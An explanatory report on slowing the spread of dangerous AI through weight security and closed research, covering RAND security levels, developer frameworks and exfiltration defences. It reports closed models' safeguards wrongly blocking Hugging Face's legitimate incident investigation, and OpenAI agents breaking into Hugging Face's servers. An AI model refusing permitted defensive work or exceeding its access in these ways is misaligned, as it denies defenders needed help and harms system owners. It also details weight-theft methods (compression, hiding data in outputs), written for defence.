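# Security and closed research as ways to slow the spread of dangerous AI systems

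## How AI systems spread and where the spread can be stopped

Security and closed research are two ways to slow proliferation, the spread of a dangerous AI capability to more people, groups or states. Security here means protecting an AI system, and the secrets used to build it, from theft. Closed research means withholding results or methods, delaying their publication, or sharing them only with selected people. Both apply mainly to frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

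Most of the abilities that make AI systems dangerous are also useful. A model that writes good software can also help write malicious software, and one that summarises biology papers may help someone plan an attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks meant to stop misuse. They work while the developer runs the model, but much less well once someone else has a copy.

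The main objection to both approaches is that keeping a capability from attackers also keeps useful tools and knowledge from everyone else, and concentrates power in the few companies and governments that already have the capability.

### What a trained model consists of

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on a huge stock of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. A large model has billions of weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and together they hold what the model has learned. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes the weights as a single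 computer file. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to secure weights, put the size of this file for frontier models in the range of terabytes.

A model also depends on its architecture (the structure of the network before training), the source code that trains and runs it, and the training data. Developing one also takes algorithmic know-how, a loose term for the methods, code and experience that a team needs to train a model.

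Training accounts for most of the cost of developing an AI system. Developers first collect and clean the data, then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and finally refine it for particular uses. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Bengio and colleagues say that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

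Running a finished model is far cheaper than training it. RAND estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words (about four tokens to three words). At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy about 15 trillion tokens, or around 12 trillion words. (RAND also gives the price as roughly $0.0065 per word, which must be a slip for per thousand words.) The comparison is crude, because anyone running a stolen model also needs machines large enough to hold it, and newer reasoning systems, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, use more computing power per question. But the gap is so wide that these corrections hardly matter.

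Weights matter more than anything else on the list because someone who has them needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, while reproducing them takes data, chips, know-how and money. RAND notes that a thief might even infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. *Certified Safe* calls access to the weights functionally equivalent to having trained the model. That seems right for using the model but too strong for building the next one, since a thief gets a finished product and may learn little about how to make a better one.

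Weights are also easier to guard than architectures or training data. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers and engineers need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. A weights file of several terabytes is harder to move unnoticed, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, so a developer can give them access through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy.

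### Five routes to new hands

A dangerous capability can reach a new holder in five ways.

| Route | What the new holder gets | What the new holder still needs | What can narrow the route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft or leak of weights | The model itself | Machines to run it | Security |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | A model to train, and access to the original's outputs | Limits on access and outputs |
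| Published or leaked methods | Know-how | Data, chips, money, staff | Closed research; security against leaks |
| Deliberate release of weights | The model itself | Machines to run it | The developer's own decision to withhold |
| Independent development | Nothing | Everything | Neither security nor closed research |

Security most directly helps prevent theft. This theft, called exfiltration, means moving weights or secrets out of a protected system without permission, and either outsiders or staff can do it. Good defences make it harder but do not rule it out. RAND ranks defences in five security levels by the attackers they should withstand, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers.

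Distillation bypasses defences that protect a model's weights, because the copier never needs access to them. A developer collects the answers of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems. They also note that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push past the frontier. It can still bring followers closer to the frontier, and keeping a model closed does not prevent this as long as customers can query it. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The accusation comes from one side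 of a rivalry, but it is technically plausible.

Methods spread through papers, code, and people who change jobs. Publishing a method saves every reader the work of developing it, though they still need chips and data to build a model. Closed research can slow this spread, but methods, like architectures, are hard to keep secret because too many people have to know them.

The simplest way for an AI system to spread is deliberate release. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, so nobody has to steal them. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. CBS News reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, concedes that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but claims that it outperforms some closed frontier models in certain categories. A closed developer can't prevent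 such releases by securing its own models or keeping its own research private, and can only try to persuade other developers not to release their weights.

The remaining route is independent development. A company or state with enough chips, data and able people can train a dangerous model from scratch. Closed research may slow it a little, by forcing it to rediscover what others know, but cannot stop it. Independent development is also getting easier. Developers are learning to spread training over many processors or data centres, which, along with distillation, reduces the dependence on large central facilities. Bengio and colleagues expect this to bring powerful systems within reach of actors with fewer resources.

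In practice, developers can combine these routes. A developer might train a base model with its own money, refine it with published methods, and then distil a competitor's closed model to gain the remaining capability. So the value of guarding any one route depends on the easiest route still open. Securing a model perfectly delays the spread very little if an equally capable one is free to download, but it may delay it a good deal if nothing comparable is available anywhere and the know-how is scarce.

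### Why nobody can take a copy back

Once a model's weights are public, no one can withdraw every copy. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers. A determined misuser can still use a copy that someone stored locally or posted elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix after release. A company that discovers a flaw in a closed model can fix it for all users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, and malicious users have every reason to keep the old one.

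Anyone with a copy of the model can also train it further on harmful examples, undo its earlier safety training, or remove the code that blocks harmful uses. The filters and account checks on the developer's servers do not come with the file. Anthropic could ban accounts that used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development because, as CBS News notes, the model ran on a system that the company oversaw. No one can cut off a user who runs a copy on a private machine.

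A public leak makes a model available to everyone, while a state that quietly steals one may well keep it to itself, adding only one new holder. That could still be very bad, because thieves do not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies towards safe deployment.

A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot undo a release, which favours waiting when the danger is unclear. This does not settle how long to wait, because delay has disadvantages too, and because a copy that nobody can recall matters less once much better models are freely available.

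### The public record of leaks and thefts

Two cases from the early years of large language models show how quickly developers can lose control of their models. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared online. The head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that it was a leaked version of one of his company's models and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

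RAND was referring to press reports of both leaks when it wrote in 2024 that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and "arguably" twice. It presumably wrote "arguably" because people could disagree about whether each model was good enough to count as leading. Bengio and colleagues, however, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

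These statements are consistent because RAND counted leaks, while Bengio and colleagues were writing about theft. Miqu leaked through someone whose employer had permission to hold the weights, and LLaMA most likely did too. Nobody is known to have broken into Meta or Mistral. The qualifiers "confirmed" and "publicly documented" also matter, because an intelligence service that had copied a frontier model would not announce it, and the victim might not know or might not say. Bengio and colleagues do list other intrusions at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. The lack of known thefts is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

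In March 2026, a wrong default setting at Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public, including draft announcements of an unreleased model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The leak did not expose any model weights.

The Fireworks AI case comes closer. Fireworks, which runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a financially motivated criminal group first took credentials and billing information. Later that month, intruders entered through an outside cloud provider, reached the company's development machines, and accessed datasets and other AI-related data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives the most detailed list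 of what was exposed, including unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, also mentions "partially created" models. These accounts probably all come from the company's own notices, so they do not independently confirm each other.

According to 杨, the attackers wanted access tokens, which they could resell so that others ran models at the victims' expense, so weights do not seem to have been the target. Still, the finding of December 2025 now needs qualifying, because intruders have reached model weights in a publicly documented attack. Those weights were unfinished, and the accounts do not establish how much the intruders copied. No public report up to mid-November 2026 appears to confirm the theft of a frontier developer's finished model. The breach also shows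 that weights are stored wherever somebody trains, adapts or runs the model, including at the suppliers of suppliers, rather than as one file in one laboratory.

### What the objection gets right

The case against withholding is strongest for open weights because their benefits are concrete. Most universities, small firms and poorer countries cannot afford to train a leading model. With downloadable weights, they can adapt an existing model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, study its flaws, and run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone. Bengio and colleagues warn that without such access, communities in low-resource regions risk being excluded from the benefits of AI.

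Defenders against cyberattacks also argue for open-weight models. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. When the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models, their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own systems, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials there. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, the companies conceded that these models carry real risks but argued that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. Some of the signatories also stand to gain commercially from wide use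 of open models. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that defenders need capable models with fewer restrictions, but weaker evidence that everyone needs them, because a developer could in principle give vetted defenders access to such models without releasing the weights.

The objection is weaker against security, because a developer that secures its weights can still sell access to the model, and the public loses nothing it had before. The worry about power is harder to dismiss. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists the loss of "potentially years of technological advantage" to rival countries among the harms of theft. Security that prevents that loss protects the lead of whoever is ahead, whether or not they use it well.

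## Choosing what to protect and against whom

Strong security costs money and slows research, so a developer cannot give everything it owns the strongest protection. It has to list its assets, judge how much harm the theft of each would cause, work out who is likely to try, and choose a level of defence to match. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) provides a questionnaire for this and suggests controls for a particular system based on the user's answers. The best-known scales for choosing a level of defence are a pair that RAND published in 2024, one for attackers and one for defences.

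### Listing the assets and judging the harm

The list of what to protect starts with the weights of each model and has to include every copy, because a thief will look for the least protected one. RAND distinguished five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on finished models, the company's own use, service to customers over the internet, and machines on which another organisation runs the model. The last is easy to forget. For example, the unfinished models that intruders reached at Fireworks AI belonged to its customers, and a customer that listed only its own servers would have left them out.

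Unpublished training methods are harder to list, because the same method may exist as code, as a document and as something several researchers remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists four properties that affect how easily a method leaks: how large and complicated it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the system's behaviour. A method's value to a thief depends on whether it works for other kinds of model and how soon others will rediscover or overtake it. The most valuable methods aren't always the easiest to defend. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough to leak in a casual conversation.

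The harm from stolen weights depends on what the model can do, and developers try to find this out by testing for dangerous abilities. RAND called such testing a young field and suggested that developers might protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them.

One can judge a method by how much of a head start it gives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. On that trend, a secret method that halves the computing requirement equals roughly eight months of the whole field's algorithmic progress. This is a rough guide at best, partly because it misses cheap techniques for improving finished models, which a small team could apply to an open-weight model without training its own.

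### Five attacker categories and five security levels

RAND's operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, rank attacking operations by their people, time, money and starting position. Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, is meant to withstand operations in the category of the same number.

| Attacker category | Approximate upper limit of the operation | Examples | Matching defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
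| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000, personal attack tools | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups pursuing low-priority targets | SL2 can likely thwart most of these efforts |
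| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major attack infrastructure; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely thwart these groups and insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million, state infrastructure and legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely thwart most of these operations |
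| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states value most | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of these operations |

The OC categories describe operations rather than organisations. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 efforts for a handful of targets. So a developer that expects a powerful state to be interested in its model still has to judge how highly that state would prioritise it.

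"Likely thwart" also allows for some failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a defence stops 95 per cent of the operations in its category. If 20 such operations attack it independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A developer with many enemies in one category may therefore need a higher level than a developer with one.

### How RAND derived the levels

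RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials, prominent specialists from the security industry and senior staff of frontier AI companies. From these interviews and the literature, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, and sorted them into nine categories. The vectors range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and military takeover. The researchers included most of them after finding that they had been used successfully somewhere. They also included some that several experts vouched for without public evidence, and some new ones that most of the experts who commented thought likely.

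The experts then helped to score how feasible each attack was for each attacker category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score estimated roughly how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. An operation succeeded if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if taking them required further attacks. Where a category contained very different attackers, the score described the one best at that attack. The researchers showed the experts draft scores, collected objections and held workshops. They set the final scores by judging where opinion centred, not by calculating an average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

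RAND placed each security measure at the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the attack that the measure blocks. If an attack scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, and higher for OC4 and OC5, the measures against it would start at SL3 and remain at SL4 and SL5, because each level includes everything below it. The rule is cautious, since an attack that scores 2 would still probably fail. Eight attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for states, so only SL4 and SL5 need measures against them.

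After applying the rule, RAND adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, partly because some measures only work together and partly because any single barrier may fail. For example, the required number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. This doubling looks more like a rule of thumb than a result of the scoring.

### Where the experts disagreed, and what one scale leaves out

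The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

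The upper levels are best read as informed guesses, partly because much of the evidence is secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counting known cases underestimates what states can do. Experts' views also seem to depend on their professional background. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on protecting methods, some with a traditional cybersecurity background doubted that expensive physical protections were worthwhile, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential against states.

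A single scale also hides differences within a category. A disgruntled engineer and a criminal syndicate both belong to OC3, though the engineer has access but little money and the syndicate has money but little access. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, and put the measures against both in SL3. SL2 therefore leaves out insiders altogether, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A developer more worried about its own staff than about organised crime might sensibly adopt SL3's insider measures before the rest of SL3.

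Strong defences in one area don't make up for weak ones in another. Excellent software security won't protect the weights from someone who can walk into the data centre. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company whose own government is willing to raid it has a much harder task than RAND's security levels suggest.

The attacker definitions may also become outdated quickly, because they are based on headcount and budget. Nevo, lead author of the 2024 scales, expects AI models to strengthen less-resourced attackers (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). If a model can do work that used to need ten specialists, a $10,000 operation may achieve what RAND's experts expected only from a much larger one, and the 2024 feasibility scores will be too low. Anyone using the scale now should categorize attackers by what they can currently do, even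 if their budget fits a lower category.

### Security thresholds in company frameworks

The largest developers have written policies that tie security to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original 2023 idea as a conditional promise that if a model exceeded a certain capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including some against theft of the model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic put the stricter safeguards into force with Claude Opus 4.

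Anthropic has since dropped a central part of that promise, its commitment to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, the industry recommendation is likely to mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans to apply at least its existing level-3 protections to more of the likely threats. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic again points the industry towards SL4, but it promises ambitious security research projects of its own rather than a specific security level. The policy's table of thresholds has no entry for help with cyberattacks.

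Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That is a real problem, and the company keeps some commitments for cases where it has a clear lead or can be confident that relevant competitors are taking similar precautions. But outsiders can no longer tell from the policy what level of security a given capability will lead the company to adopt.

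Google DeepMind has moved partly in the other direction. In February 2025, it first attached recommended security levels to its capability thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a lower set of thresholds meant to catch significant risks before they become severe. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company also raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures fill much of the gap between SL2 and SL3.

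Under the framework, Google DeepMind may also accept less than the recommended level of security if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer relied on that comparison, none would have to improve its security. The company may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two capability thresholds. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. The same update removed persuasion from the framework, while Google DeepMind still has a threshold for harmful manipulation. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, OpenAI applies security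 controls to models with High capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement, but had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability.

That omission soon mattered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. A developer that waits until a model reaches a threshold to decide what the threshold requires will have to decide in a hurry.

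### The availability test

Before choosing a security level, a developer should ask whether stealing the model would give a thief anything that isn't already free to download. RAND says that once a model's weights are public, securing particular copies has no further value. The same reasoning applies, with more care, to a secret model that public models have caught up with.

"Equivalent" has to refer to the dangerous ability, because an open-weight model may match a closed one on general tests and still be much worse at finding software flaws. The closed model's weights may also contain other things worth protecting, such as traces of confidential data used to adapt the model for a customer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. The test also concerns only secrecy, and a developer still has to stop intruders from altering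 a model that customers rely on, even if copies of the original are widely available.

Comparing a model with what the public already has is different from comparing its security with a competitor's, as Google DeepMind's exit allows. If equivalent weights are public, theft adds almost nothing. If a competitor merely guards an equivalent model badly, a thief still has to steal it, and the competitor may improve its defences next month. (The related question of how much risk an open release adds belongs to the decision whether to publish weights.)

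What needs the strongest protection also changes over time. If open models stay less than a year behind the leading closed ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, the strongest protection for a particular model may be useful for only about that long. But RAND estimated that measures against the most capable states could take around five years to develop and install. A developer therefore has to plan its highest security levels for models it has not yet trained. It can use the availability test to decide when older models no longer need this scarce, expensive protection.

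### A worked example

A developer might have an old model, a new model that gives real help with cyberattacks, and an unpublished training method that it used only for the new model.

The old model gets SL1 because several open-weight models match it, including on tests of dangerous abilities, and it contains no confidential customer data. A thief could more easily download one of those models. SL1 still provides ordinary protection against tampering and casual intrusion. However, the developer should keep this model away from the machines that hold its other assets, because an intruder could reach them through a weakly defended server.

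The new model in this example gets SL3. Tests show that a moderately skilled group can use it to break into systems the group couldn't breach before, and no open-weight model helps nearly as much. Criminal groups would gain most, and they have the motive and means to attempt the theft. An employee who could sell them a copy might also try to steal it, which rules out SL2. The leading states already have skilled attackers, so they would gain less from a model that mainly helps less skilled ones.

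That last step is the most debatable. A state might still steal the model for commercial reasons or to learn how it works, and might then leak it. If later tests showed that the model also helped experts do things they could not do before, SL4 would be the better choice. Either way, the protection has to be in place during training, as soon as the unfinished weights have the dangerous ability, because they can be stolen before release. The developer can lower the security level once open-weight models have the same ability.

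The training method needs its own security level, separate from the one for model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define insight security levels for methods, ISL1 to ISL5, meant to counter the same five categories of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Under their scheme, a developer can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

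Suppose the method can be described in two pages, 30 researchers use it, it works on many kinds of model, and the developer expects others to find it within a year. Few criminals could use it themselves, but competitors and states with enough chips could, and the easiest way to get it is through someone who knows it. ISL3 is appropriate because it is meant to withstand insiders and industrial spies.

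ISL4 would offer more protection against states, but it would restrict where researchers work and travel, and some of its measures take so long to set up that competitors might find the method first. ISL2 would be enough if the developer expected competitors to find the method within weeks, but the case for ISL4 would be much stronger if it expected its advantage to last for years. The new model's weights may reveal part of the method, so the developer should protect them for as long as the method is worth keeping secret, even if the model's abilities become common sooner.

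## Protecting model weights against criminals and insiders

The new model in the worked example needs SL3, the security level meant to protect against criminal groups and dishonest employees. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls for reaching that level, adapted from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security measures. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months, or about five to ten a week. That timetable is a design aim, and a company that doesn't yet know where all the copies of its weights are will probably need the full year.

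SL3 builds on SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of ordinary computer security. At SL1, every employee has a separate account, logs in with a password and a second factor such as a code on a phone, and can open only what the job requires. The IT team installs updates within two weeks. SL2 replaces phone codes with hardware keys, because RAND found that slightly more advanced trickery defeats the codes. It also shortens the update deadline to seven days for personal devices. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer that had missed such an update. The attacker used a flaw in a media program that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

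### Fewer copies and fewer people

A security team should start by finding every copy of the weights, because later controls protect only the copies it knows about. At SL2, weights may be stored on servers but never on laptops, and the team must either block stray copies or regularly search the network for them. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers, and researchers cannot make another copy. The machines that hold the weights do nothing else and, unlike most rented cloud machines, are not shared with other companies.

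Keeping model weights only on guarded central machines stops a thief from taking a forgotten copy elsewhere. This is less convenient for researchers, who have to book time on those machines to try an idea instead of copying the model to a spare server. The control fails when people overlook copies that software makes automatically. Training programs save the unfinished model at intervals so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work, and backup systems duplicate any files they find.

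The next step is to reduce the number of people who can use those copies, because each account with access gives a thief another person to bribe or another password to steal. Under SL2, the whole development team concerned still has access, and the experts RAND consulted never agreed on how far SL3 should cut that number. The drawback is that researchers who lose access have to ask a colleague to run their experiments.

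This control often fails because of exceptions. Experts told RAND about "break glass" accounts, which let administrators, lawyers or compliance staff reach sensitive material in an emergency, sometimes including all the encryption keys. These accounts bypass most other defences, and their owners may know little about security. A team will miss them if it counts only researchers when working out who has access.

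### Using a model without reading its weights

A developer can safely let more people work with a model if they never need to read its weights. At SL3, even authorised users cannot read the weights directly. RAND suggests two ways to arrange this.

One way to protect model weights is to offer a short list of functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers can send and receive text. Researchers who train the model further get two more functions, one that runs data forward through the model and one that sends correction signals backward through it. The review has to be thorough, because even a function that returns a single harmless-looking number may reveal all the weights if someone calls it often enough. RAND also wants these interfaces to use as little outside code as possible, since a flaw in an outside library could expose the weights despite the review.

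The other way is to let researchers run any code they like on a sealed server that releases very little data. This suits people who study a model's inner workings and cannot predict which functions they will need. However, they can export only a few of their results, and the protection depends entirely on how low the developer sets the limit on released data.

SL3 also requires more than one person to approve certain sensitive actions. Good candidates would be adding a new function to the approved list or raising someone's data allowance. A lone insider then needs an accomplice, and an intruder needs a second stolen account. Researchers have to wait for a colleague's approval, which is most inconvenient at night or just before a deadline. The control fails if approvers accept requests without reading them, and a team can check for this by occasionally submitting a request that the approvers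 should refuse.

Logging helps catch anyone who gets past these barriers. SL2 requires companies to record every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit. At SL3, staff also review the logs, software flags unusual behaviour, and the team compares its machines with a known clean configuration to see whether anyone has altered them. Knowing that the company monitors their use of the weights may also deter some employees from misusing them. But a log is useful only if somebody reads it, and staff soon start to ignore a system that raises hundreds of false alarms a day.

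### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by running the model in a part of the hardware that the machine's other software cannot access. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how this works on recent NVIDIA chips. The hardware encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, and it locks out the cloud company's own management software. This helps most when a developer rents its machines, because the developer can then place less trust in the owner's staff and the other tenants.

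Confidential computing does not fully protect model weights. According to Jain and colleagues, the weights remain unencrypted in the GPU's working memory, where access rules protect them from other software but not necessarily from someone who can physically probe the chip. If a model runs across many machines, a single machine without confidential computing breaks the protection. The technology also does not stop an authorised user from misusing an approved function.

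It also slows responses by about 10 to 20 per cent, and Jain and colleagues say this is why most models run without it. They have an interest in stressing these drawbacks, since they propose a complementary method that scatters the weights around the GPU's memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They present their method as a way to make theft harder, but it does not help once an intruder controls the host machine's operating system.

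RAND lists confidential computing under SL4 but also names it among the urgent priorities for frontier developers. In mid-2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technique was valuable but did not consider it ready for production. A developer that serves an SL3 model from rented machines now has good reason to adopt it early.

### How outflow limits buy time

Weights are large, and an outflow limit takes advantage of that by capping how much data may leave the system that holds them. The time a thief needs is

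days = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × data leaving unnoticed per day).

A thief who can extract 1 GB a day needs 1,000 days to steal one terabyte of weights. If the thief can first compress the weights tenfold, the theft takes 100 days. Each extra day is another chance for monitoring to catch the thief. If that chance is 1 per cent a day, the thief has a 37 per cent chance of going undetected for 100 days (0.99¹⁰⁰), but only about one chance in 23,000 of going undetected for 1,000. After 1,000 days, the model may also be out of date by the time the theft is complete.

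RAND suggests keeping the sealed research server's total yearly output below 1 per cent of the size of the weights. Its example limit of 400 KB an hour would allow 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model.

RAND's other, looser suggestion is to allow each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte that way, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief will keep only four bits of each weight. That would shrink a typical 16-bit model to a quarter of its size, and the intruder would then need only five months. A team that uses individual allowances should therefore also cap the total output across all accounts.

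RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on how much data can leave a server. Some thought them extremely useful and barely noticeable to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How well a limit works must depend partly on the server. A research server can work with a tight limit, but a popular service may have to send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and a limit high enough to allow that would also allow a thief to copy out the weights.

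Limits also fail if someone can raise them. RAND warns that an attacker with an employee's credentials might reset the counters that restrict customers' use of a model. Network limits can't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so SL3 also requires two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines, frequent patrols (hourly, for example), and regular searches for unauthorised devices.

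### How far a thief could compress the weights

The compression factor in the formula is uncertain. Companies already compress models up to about fourfold to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much smaller a model can get when it can be repaired afterward.

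They first compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the amount used in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. A leading conventional method reduced the model's score to chance level at this level of compression. The paper describes the result as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14.

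A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. Compressing it slightly more than tenfold, to about 1.5 bits per weight, cut its score from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent. At about fivefold compression it still lost five points, and the new method did no better than the conventional one. This model had received only a twentieth as much repair training, so a thief who trained it for longer might get better results.

The paper's most alarming figure is 160-fold compression for Llama-3-70B, a model ten times larger again. Brown and colleagues got this figure by comparing the compressed numbers with the originals, and did not fully test what the compressed model could still do. Tenfold compression is a prudent planning assumption, but these experiments don't establish that a frontier model would still work after it.

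The same study estimates how long a theft from a public service might take. It assumes that an intruder already controls the server and hides stolen data in ordinary answers to accounts the intruder also controls. The model has 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 TB. With the study's upper limits of 200,000 such accounts and a tenth of each answer carrying hidden data, its formula gives these times:

| What each account receives per day | Hidden data per day | Time to take the full weights | Time after 32-fold compression |
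| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 6 days | 4 to 5 hours |

The 32-fold figure is deliberately extreme. At roughly 28-fold, even the small model lost eight points. But producing one image a day per account speeds up the theft more than 32-fold compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that produce images and speech. The language model then needs to send out only text, so the developer can set a much tighter limit.

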